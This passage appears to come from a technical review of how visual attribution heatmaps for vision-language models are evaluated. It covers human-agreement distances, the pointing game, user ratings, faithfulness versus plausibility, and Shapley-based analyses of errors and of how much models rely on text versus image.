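They score a heatmap by two distances, both in patch widths. Let $m_1, m_2, m_3$ be the heatmap's three highest-scoring patches, in order, and $h_1, h_2, h_3$ the people's three. With $d$ as the straight-line distance between two patches,

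$$\text{TID1} = \min_{j}\, d(m_1, h_j), \qquad \text{TID3} = \min_{i,j}\, d(m_i, h_j).$$

TID1, the Top1 Interpretability Distance, is the distance from the heatmap's top patch to the nearest of the three patches that people chose. TID3 is the smallest distance between any of the heatmap's top three patches and any of those three.

Suppose people chose the patches in row 5, columns 6 and 7, and in row 6, column 6. The heatmap's top three patches, in order, are in row 7, column 8; row 2, column 10; and row 6, column 6. The nearest patch people chose is two rows and one column away from the top patch, so TID1 is √5, or about 2.2. TID3 is zero because the third patch is one that people chose. The second patch is more than four patch widths from anything people chose, but this doesn't affect either score.

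The table compares Zhu and colleagues' heatmaps with those of LVLM-Interpret, a 2024 tool by Stan and colleagues that displays a VLM's attention weights. Lower values are better.

| Model | TID1, Shapley | TID1, LVLM-Interpret | TID3, Shapley | TID3, LVLM-Interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.905 | 3.642 | 0.387 | 1.632 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.901 | 3.501 | 0.378 | 1.698 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 0.902 | 3.653 | 0.325 | 1.643 |
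| ShareGPT4V-13B | 1.142 | 3.747 | 0.446 | 1.768 |

On all four models, the top Shapley patch is about one patch width from the nearest human choice, while LVLM-Interpret's top patch is about three and a half patch widths away.

### How good is a distance of 0.9?

LLaVA-1.5-7B's TID3 of 0.387 is the smallest distance in each image between the model's top three regions and people's, averaged over images. Zhu and colleagues mistakenly read it as the average distance between those regions. TID3 cannot exceed TID1, because it takes the minimum over a set of distances that includes all those used for TID1. One matching patch out of three is also enough for a perfect score. The low TID3 values therefore add little to the TID1 results.

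Zhu and colleagues don't report scores for randomly chosen patches, but a rough estimate is possible. Two patches chosen at random from the grid are about 6 patch widths apart on average. TID1 is more lenient because it uses the nearest of three human patches. If those three form a tight L-shaped cluster at the centre of the image, a random patch has an average TID1 of about 4.1, and three random patches have an average TID3 of about 2.6. Both averages rise if the cluster is away from the centre.

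By this standard, the Shapley heatmaps are far better than chance. LVLM-Interpret's TID1 of 3.5 to 3.7 is only a little better than a random patch would get on central objects, so it is a weak baseline. Similarly, *GLIMPSE* found that raw attention in a different model had almost no rank correlation (0.015) with heatmaps made by people.

A rule that always picks a patch in the middle of the image would be a more demanding comparison. Photographers often put their subject there, so this rule might score better than LVLM-Interpret without using the question or the model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared few methods and explain that few existed for VLMs, but this rule doesn't require a published method.

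The dataset could also provide a human standard for the heatmaps: how far one annotator's choices typically are from those of the others. Zhu and colleagues don't report this distance. If it is 0.9 patch widths, the heatmaps are already about as close as a person would be, but if it is only 0.3, there is room for improvement.

Annotators skipped images in which the object was large or absent. Skipping large objects makes the test more informative, because almost any central patch would land on one. But without absent objects, the test excludes cases where a model answers "Yes" about something that isn't there, which may be when a user most needs an explanation. The remaining questions are about visible objects of limited size, whose expected location is obvious.

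### The pointing game

Many studies use a simpler test, the pointing game, which needs only labelled objects. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for image classifiers. The test takes the highest point of the heatmap for a named object and counts a hit if that point lies on any labelled instance of the object. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over object categories.

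Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 27.7% on COCO and 69.5% on VOC07, another set of labelled photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established attribution method, scored lower than this baseline on VOC07 with one of the classifiers, at 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The baseline's score fell to 42.6% on that subset.

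Chen and colleagues applied the game to VLMs, using words for objects in COCO captions. They counted hits first with a box around the object and then with its exact outline. The table gives the percentages for two of their four models.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | LLaVA-1.5-7B, outline | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, box | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.7 | 11.7 | 21.8 | 14.3 |
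| TAM | 18.2 | 14.3 | 53.7 | 40.6 |
| IGOS++ | 66.2 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 59.6 |
| EAGLE | 80.5 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 |

EAGLE scores highest on all four models, at 78% to 81% for boxes and 74% to 78% for outlines. The sample may be small. All eight scores for LLaVA-1.5 are multiples of 1/77, apart from differences in the last digit, which suggests the test used 77 words or a small multiple of that. If it used 77, EAGLE's lead over IGOS++ for boxes would be 11 words.

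Chen and colleagues include no centre baseline. The 27.7% from 2016 isn't directly comparable, because that study used different images and allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object. But LLaVA-CAM's scores for outlines are low enough that pointing at the centre might well beat them.

The same experiment shows that pointing scores and faithfulness scores can rank methods differently. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, IGOS++ points to the right object more often than TAM in the pointing game. But it does worse when the model is tested on altered images, where its insertion area minus its deletion area is 0.134 for the same kind of words, compared with 0.260 for TAM. The ranking also reverses on the smaller Qwen model.

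### Asking people to rate the heatmaps

Cafagna and colleagues asked people to rate finished heatmaps instead of marking regions. They tested whether people preferred heatmaps whose players came from the model's image encoder to heatmaps whose players were grid squares. They recruited 14 AI researchers who knew explanation methods, most of them doctoral students, because they doubted that crowd workers would rate the explanation rather than the model's answer.

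Each participant saw 40 images, each with a question, the model's answer and one heatmap. For each image, one group saw the encoder-based heatmap and the other saw the grid version. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement): that the highlighted areas were detailed enough to understand how the model produced the answer, that these areas covered everything relevant, and that the participant felt they understood how the system makes its decisions.

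| Statement | Grid | Encoder-based regions |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2.46 | 2.18 |
| Completeness | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| Satisfaction | 2.51 | 2.32 |

Cafagna and colleagues conclude that people consistently perceived the encoder-based heatmaps as better. The ratings support this for detail, but they are tied for completeness and the gain in satisfaction is small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 1.5. If all 560 ratings of each statement were independent, the difference would be 2.3 standard errors for detail and 1.5 for satisfaction. But each person gave 40 of those ratings, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

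The participants also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Some said that wrong answers had affected their ratings, although Cafagna and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ratings and the answers' similarity to reference captions.

The better rating for detail may partly reflect how coarse the grid's 12 squares were. The satisfaction statement also measures whether people *feel* they understand the model, and they can feel this even when a heatmap has little to do with the model's answer.

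### A convincing heatmap can still be wrong

Suppose a user asks whether an image contains a snowboard, and the model answers "Yes" only because it recognises a ski slope. It would give the same answer without the board. A faithful heatmap would be brightest on the snow, but people would mark the board, so the heatmap would get a poor TID1. An object detector searching for a snowboard would get a nearly perfect score without running the VLM. Its heatmap would be the same for every VLM, even one that ignored the image, so it would not reveal the flaw that the analyst needs to find.

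Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of explanations nor human labels. People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood that reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Labels reflect what people think the model should do, so they are a poor guide to its reasoning when the model makes a mistake. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that even an edge detector, which has no connection with the model's prediction, can produce a plausible picture.

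A model can answer correctly without using the region people would use. In an example from *GLIMPSE*, a VLM correctly identifies a clay tennis court. People concentrated on the player, while the heatmap highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The surface is good evidence for the answer, arguably better than the player, but highlighting it would lower the heatmap's score in a comparison with people.

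Low agreement is also ambiguous, because an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from an error in either the model or the explanation method, and inspecting the picture can't separate the two (*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, 2022). For example, Xing and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.20 between their VLM heatmaps and human ones from the VQA-HAT dataset, and concluded that VLMs look at different regions from people. *GLIMPSE* reports +0.25 on the same dataset and attributes the earlier result to the explanation method. But it also used a different model and possibly different images, so the two correlations can't settle which interpretation is right.

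Agreement with people is stronger evidence for a method that has no other way to find the object. Zhu and colleagues' perceptron has no access to the pixels or to the meaning of "snowboard". If LLaVA's answers didn't depend on the area around the object, or if the estimates were mostly noise, the top patch would rarely be so close to the human choices. The low TID1 is therefore indirect evidence that the method works on average for visible objects. The same score would be much weaker evidence if it came from a detector, or from a method that tends to highlight prominent objects, as Ky and colleagues suspect TAM and LLaVA-CAM do.

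Human heatmaps can also predict a model's behaviour fairly well. *GLIMPSE* ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the patches ranked by people's attention. With up to 30% of the patches removed, the human ranking had the lowest deletion area, at 0.589, compared with 0.617 for GLIMPSE's own heatmaps and at least 0.719 for the other methods. The human ranking also had the highest insertion area, at 0.502 against GLIMPSE's 0.424. So this model mostly depended on the regions that people consider important, though these averages can't identify the individual images where it did not.

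### Why plausibility still matters

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people need an explanation to be plausible to understand it, and that a useful explanation must be both understandable and faithful to some minimum degree. If a heatmap spreads credit over 60 small squares, a user may learn nothing from it about the answer, even if the values are exact.

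*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as a separate criterion because plausible explanations are easier for people to accept and interpret. The review also states that different inputs should produce different explanations. A method that always points at the centre would fail this requirement, even if it scored well in the pointing game.

But accepting an explanation is harmful if the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, with an explanation the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

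Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

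Researchers can avoid confusing plausibility with faithfulness by reporting them separately. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* measures plausibility by overlap with human-drawn masks and faithfulness by deletion and insertion.

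## What the heatmaps have been used to find

Researchers have also used heatmaps to study how a model reaches its answers and why it makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5, using only a few images per question. Others have removed the regions that seem to cause an error, or added up Shapley values to compare the image's influence with the text's.

### Answers from intermediate layers

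The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, and normally only the last one's output becomes an answer. An analyst can also convert an earlier layer's output directly into token probabilities to see what the answer would have been at that point. This method is common, but Zhu and colleagues don't describe how they obtained answers from individual layers. They drew heatmaps for several layers on two images, the frisbee player and a kitchen with blue bananas.

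For the frisbee image, layer 27 gave a wrong answer, and its map put little weight on the frisbee. Layer 28 gave the right answer, and its map was brightest near the frisbee. For the banana image, layer 21 already gave the right answer, but with a fairly low likelihood and a diffuse map. By layer 27, the likelihood was higher and the bananas dominated the map. Zhu and colleagues conclude that earlier layers tend to have dispersed attention and give wrong answers, while later ones focus on the target and answer correctly.

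"Attention" is misleading here because the map for layer 28 shows how masking patches affects the result of all the computation up to that layer, not just what layer 28 itself adds. A diffuse map can also be a side effect of a low likelihood. If the likelihood of "Frisbee" at layer 27 were 0.03 with the full image and 0.01 with every patch masked, the 144 values would add up to only 0.02, and sampling error could hide any pattern in them. The map would then become clearer at layer 28 simply because the likelihood had risen.

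Two images also can't show how common the pattern is. If only 22% of all images showed it, two drawn at random would both show it about 5% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues don't say that they chose theirs at random. Even one selected example can show that a pattern occurs or refute a claim about all images, but estimating how often it occurs takes a representative sample.

A larger study would be feasible. One run of the model produces the outputs of all its layers, so the same 1,000 masked images could supply the likelihoods for all 32 maps. At 150 seconds per image, 100 images would take a little over four hours, plus the time to train a surrogate for each extra layer.

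### Scattered maps

Zhu and colleagues noticed another kind of diffuse map when they asked about objects that were not in the picture. In their example, the map for a question about children was brightest on the child, while the map for a question about cars was scattered over the whole image, which contained no cars. They suggest that the model bases a negative answer on the entire image, so no single feature dominates.

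The map may instead show noise. If the likelihood of "No" is 0.96 for the intact picture and 0.94 for the fully masked one, the average patch value is about 0.00014, and a sampling error of 0.001 per patch would be seven times as large. If the plotting routine then stretches these values over the full colour range, bright patches will appear in random places, as they would for a model that answered "No" without using the image.

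Zhu and colleagues' explanation requires a large total effect. If the likelihood of "No" rose from 0.30 with everything masked to 0.96 with the full image, the patches' Shapley values would sum to 0.66, and an even spread would mean that the whole picture supported the answer. Measuring these two likelihoods takes two model runs. The analyst can also repeat the estimate with new random masks, because real contributions, unlike noise, would reappear in the same patches. Zhu and colleagues used three random seeds, so they already had maps to compare.

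Some models give negative answers whatever the image shows. Parcalabescu and Frank asked BakLLaVA, which combines LLaVA-1.5's architecture with a different language model, whether single captions were correct. It rejected every caption, right or wrong, possibly because "incorrect" was always the second option. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna tended to accept captions, accepting 71% of the correct ones but rejecting only 47% of the wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to measure the total effect for each model and question.

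Zhu and colleagues also compared photographs, cartoons and sketches of a shark and a dog, using the questions about the dorsal fin and the colour of the nose. The important patches for the shark stayed near the fin in all three styles but were more scattered in the sketches. Zhu and colleagues suspect that sketches are harder because they contain less visual information. The black masks could also scatter the patches, since they stand out against white paper even where nothing is drawn. Repeating the calculation with white masks would test this.

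The maps were more stable when only the wording changed. In one example, several versions of a question about a car's colour gave maps centred on the car, and questions about a camera gave maps centred on the camera. The correlations between maps for reworded questions peaked above 0.6. At 0.6, one map accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other, so two maps can agree on the main object and still rank the remaining patches quite differently. Stable maps can also be inaccurate, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would give the same map for every wording.

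### Explaining a wrong answer

In two of the four LLaVA-1.5-7B mistakes that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, the model missed an object that was present. When asked about a remote control, it said there was none, and the heatmap highlighted the wrist of the woman holding it. When asked about a snowboard, it said there was none, and the heatmap highlighted an area to the upper right, near the skier. Zhu and colleagues attribute both mistakes to the objects' small size.

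These two maps are harder to interpret than they look. If a map explains the answer "No", its bright patches are those that make "No" more likely. The remote should therefore not be bright, whether the model overlooked it or recognised it but still answered "No". Its value could distinguish the two cases, as it would be near zero if the model had overlooked the remote and clearly negative if the model had used it as evidence against "No". The wrist may also be only one patch away from the remote, about the average distance between the method's top patch and the nearest human choice.

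In the other two mistakes, the model reported an object that was absent. A truck dominated the map for a question about a car, and an office desk did so for a question about a dining table. These maps are easier to interpret because the highlighted objects made the wrong "Yes" more likely. It is less clear whether the answers are visual errors, since some people would call the truck a car, and a desk can be hard to tell from a dining table.

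A simple test to follow up on the maps is to mask the truck and ask the question again. If the answer changes to "No", the model was relying on the truck, but if it stays "Yes", something else was enough to produce it. Zhu and colleagues don't report this test for any of the four mistakes.

### Removing the cause of an error

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test with EAGLE, their search method. They took RePOPE questions that a model had answered incorrectly, both false "Yes" and false "No" answers, and computed the attribution for the first token of each correct answer. They then removed the regions that seemed to cause the error, a few at a time, and checked whether the model's written answer became correct.

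They report two measures. The average minimal correction region is the average share of the image's regions they had to remove to correct the answer. The correction success rate is the percentage of errors they corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions. The table compares EAGLE with the best of three rival methods, LLaVA-CAM, IGOS++ and TAM, on each measure.

| Model | Regions removed, EAGLE | Regions removed, best rival | Corrected within 10%, EAGLE | Corrected within 10%, best rival |
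|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4% | 47.7% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.5% | 44.6% | 80.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 35.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.8% | 40.8% | 80.0% | 38.8% |

Removing regions to see whether the error is corrected gives stronger evidence than a heatmap next to a wrong answer, because it can show that the proposed cause is wrong. For LLaVA-1.5, removing up to six regions, or 10% of the roughly 64 in each image, failed to correct 22.5% of the errors.

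Removing regions according to any map would probably correct some errors. On LLaVA-1.5's errors, LLaVA-CAM had an insertion area of 0.410 and a deletion area of 0.419, no better than would be expected from a random order. Removing regions according to its maps still corrected 19.7% of the errors within the 10% limit, though this is far below EAGLE's 77.5%. However, no single sample size below 500 errors could produce all four methods' success rates for LLaVA-1.5, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same errors.

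EAGLE also has an advantage in this test because it is given the correct answer and tries thousands of altered images to make that answer more likely. If the model is almost undecided between "Yes" and "No", this search may find regions whose removal changes the answer even though they had little to do with the mistake. A useful control would be to use the same search to try to make correct answers wrong. If removing 10% of the regions reversed most of these too, the corrections would show mainly that the answers are easy to change.

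The examples make it plausible that the heatmaps identify a real cause of the error in at least some cases. EAGLE linked LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly covered by a fork, but recognised it after Chen and colleagues removed the head of the fork. Users cannot detect errors this way, because the procedure starts from answers already known to be wrong.

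Shapley heatmaps could be tested in the same way. The patches with the most negative values in the map for the correct answer are the most likely causes of the error. An analyst could mask up to 14 of them, about 10% of a 144-patch image, and have the model answer again after masking each one.

### Comparing the image with the text

Shapley values can also measure how much a model uses the image as a whole. MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2022, adds up the absolute Shapley values of the image patches and of the text tokens. The text's share is

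$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

and the rest is the image's share. Absolute values count every influence on the prediction, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

Earlier studies disagreed on whether image-text models relied more on the image or on the text. They removed or swapped one of the two and measured the loss of accuracy. With MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank found that the answer depended on the model. Among the encoders they tested, CLIP used both about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. Fine-tuning a model could also change the balance.

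In their later study of VLMs that generate text, Parcalabescu and Frank divided most images into 36 patches, to roughly match the number of text tokens in the prompt. They treated each output token's probability as a separate payoff. Before averaging over the output tokens, they divided each token's set of Shapley values by the sum of its absolute values, so that each output token had the same total weight.

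The researchers tested four VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. They used 100 random examples from each dataset because the calculation took about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models. The table shows their results for VQA, a set of open questions about photographs. The last two columns give the text's share when the model explained its answer after giving it and when it wrote its reasoning before answering.

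| Model | Correct answers | Text share, answer | Text share, later explanation | Text share, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

The text's share of the answer was also between 84% and 96% on GQA, another question-answering dataset, and on its balanced version, which has weaker language biases. Parcalabescu and Frank write that the models used text more on the balanced version, but the figures they quote are for the ordinary version. In their table, the text's share is the same or slightly lower on the balanced version.

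They conclude that these models rely heavily on text. But the image may have determined more than 3% of the answers, even with a text share of 97%. In another test, the models chose between two captions for a COCO photograph. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose correctly in all 100 cases, with a text share of 96%. Without the photograph, the two captions should be about equally plausible, so the model would have been right in only about half the cases.

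The text gets so much credit partly because it poses the question. Suppose the correct caption is option A, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.96 with both inputs, 0.50 with the text alone and zero without the text, since nothing then asks for a letter. With the whole image and the whole text as the two players,

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.96 - 0.50) + 0\big] = 0.23, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.50 + 0.96\big] = 0.73.$$

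The text's share is 76%, even though only the image shows which caption is correct. Taking absolute values can raise the share further. If one word adds 0.2 to the probability and another subtracts 0.2, they contribute 0.4 to the text's total even though their effects cancel.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the high text shares. Parcalabescu and Frank use about two model runs per player, so the individual values are probably noisy. But noise affects patches and text tokens alike, and there are similar numbers of both, so it should push the shares towards 50%.

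However, noise could account for part of the fall in the text's share when the models explain their answers. Grammar largely determines many of the words in an explanation, so their probabilities barely change when parts of the input are masked. The scaling gives these small, partly accidental changes the same weight as the large changes for an informative word. Noise can't account for the whole fall, because mPLUG-Owl3's text share fell by only two points under the same procedure. The large falls for BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral suggest that these two models use the image more when they explain an answer than when they give it.

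VTRACE, which is more recent, treats the image and the text as two players, so the split between them doesn't depend on the number of patches or words. But it too gives the text credit for containing the question.

### Traffic scenes

*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), an anonymous workshop submission, applies PixelSHAP to driving, where an engineer may need to know which pedestrian made a model recommend braking. The test set has 250 street scenes from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. Three annotators each picked an object at random and wrote a question that required looking at it. The study kept only scenes on which the annotators largely agreed.

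The table shows how often the highest-scoring object was the one the annotators chose. RISE-Objects masks random sets of objects and measures the change in the response.

| Model | PixelSHAP | RISE-Objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.7% | 47.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.9% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 55.8% | 44.8% |

Always choosing the largest object scores 38.4%. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* attributes PixelSHAP's lead over RISE-Objects to Shapley values, but PixelSHAP relies mainly on masking one object at a time, which is an efficient way to find the object when each question is about only one. The number of model runs is unclear, because one passage gives 100 to 300 for a scene with 10 to 15 objects and another gives two to three per object, which would be 20 to 45.

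The comparison on ordinary COCO photographs has another problem. PixelSHAP's scores match Goldshmidt's to the first decimal, but Goldshmidt says GPT-4o wrote the questions, while this study attributes them to human annotators.

The traffic results don't yet show that PixelSHAP can find dangerous failures. For GPT-4o, the object PixelSHAP ranked highest differed from the annotators' choice in 36% of scenes. In some of these scenes the model may have relied on the wrong road user, which is the failure an engineer needs to find, while in others the attribution may be wrong. Masking the top-ranked object and the annotators' object separately would help distinguish the two cases. The method takes 35 to 65 seconds per image, so it suits checks during development but not live use in a car.

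### Descriptions of maps

In *What do you see?* (2025), Dinga and Schiewe studied VLM-generated map descriptions for blind and visually impaired readers. They gave Moondream2, a small VLM, eight maps showing London and Vancouver at two scales, with and without labels. They masked squares of each map and computed Shapley values for individual words in the description.

At the smaller scale of 1:50,000, the model named both cities when the labels were present. The squares with the highest values for the word "London" contained the labels "London" and "City of London". Within the second label, the square with "London" scored higher than the neighbouring square with "City of". For "Vancouver", the square with the highest value also contained the city's name.

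The maps without labels test whether the model needed the label to name the city. It called the unlabelled Vancouver "a city", so it had needed that label. It still named London, and the Shapley values for the word "London" were spread across the map. Dinga and Schiewe suggest that the model recognised the city from its layout. The London label had a high Shapley value on the labelled map even though the model could name the city without it. This can happen when an image contains the same evidence twice.

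This scattered heatmap is better evidence than the one for the absent cars. The prompt, "What do you see?", doesn't mention London, so the model is unlikely to produce the name when the map is fully masked. The image therefore probably has a large total effect on the word, and without labels the credit has to go to other parts of the map.

Dinga and Schiewe have Moondream2 write a new description for each masked map, then pass the descriptions to DistilBART, a separate language model. From their account, DistilBART appears to calculate the likelihood of the original words, so the Shapley values may not come from Moondream2's probabilities. If so, a different language model could give different values for the same descriptions.

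At 1:25,000, Moondream2 named neither city, even when the maps had labels. Its descriptions of the unlabelled maps were longer and mentioned colours and street patterns instead. Dinga and Schiewe do not settle on a reason and expect other models to behave differently.
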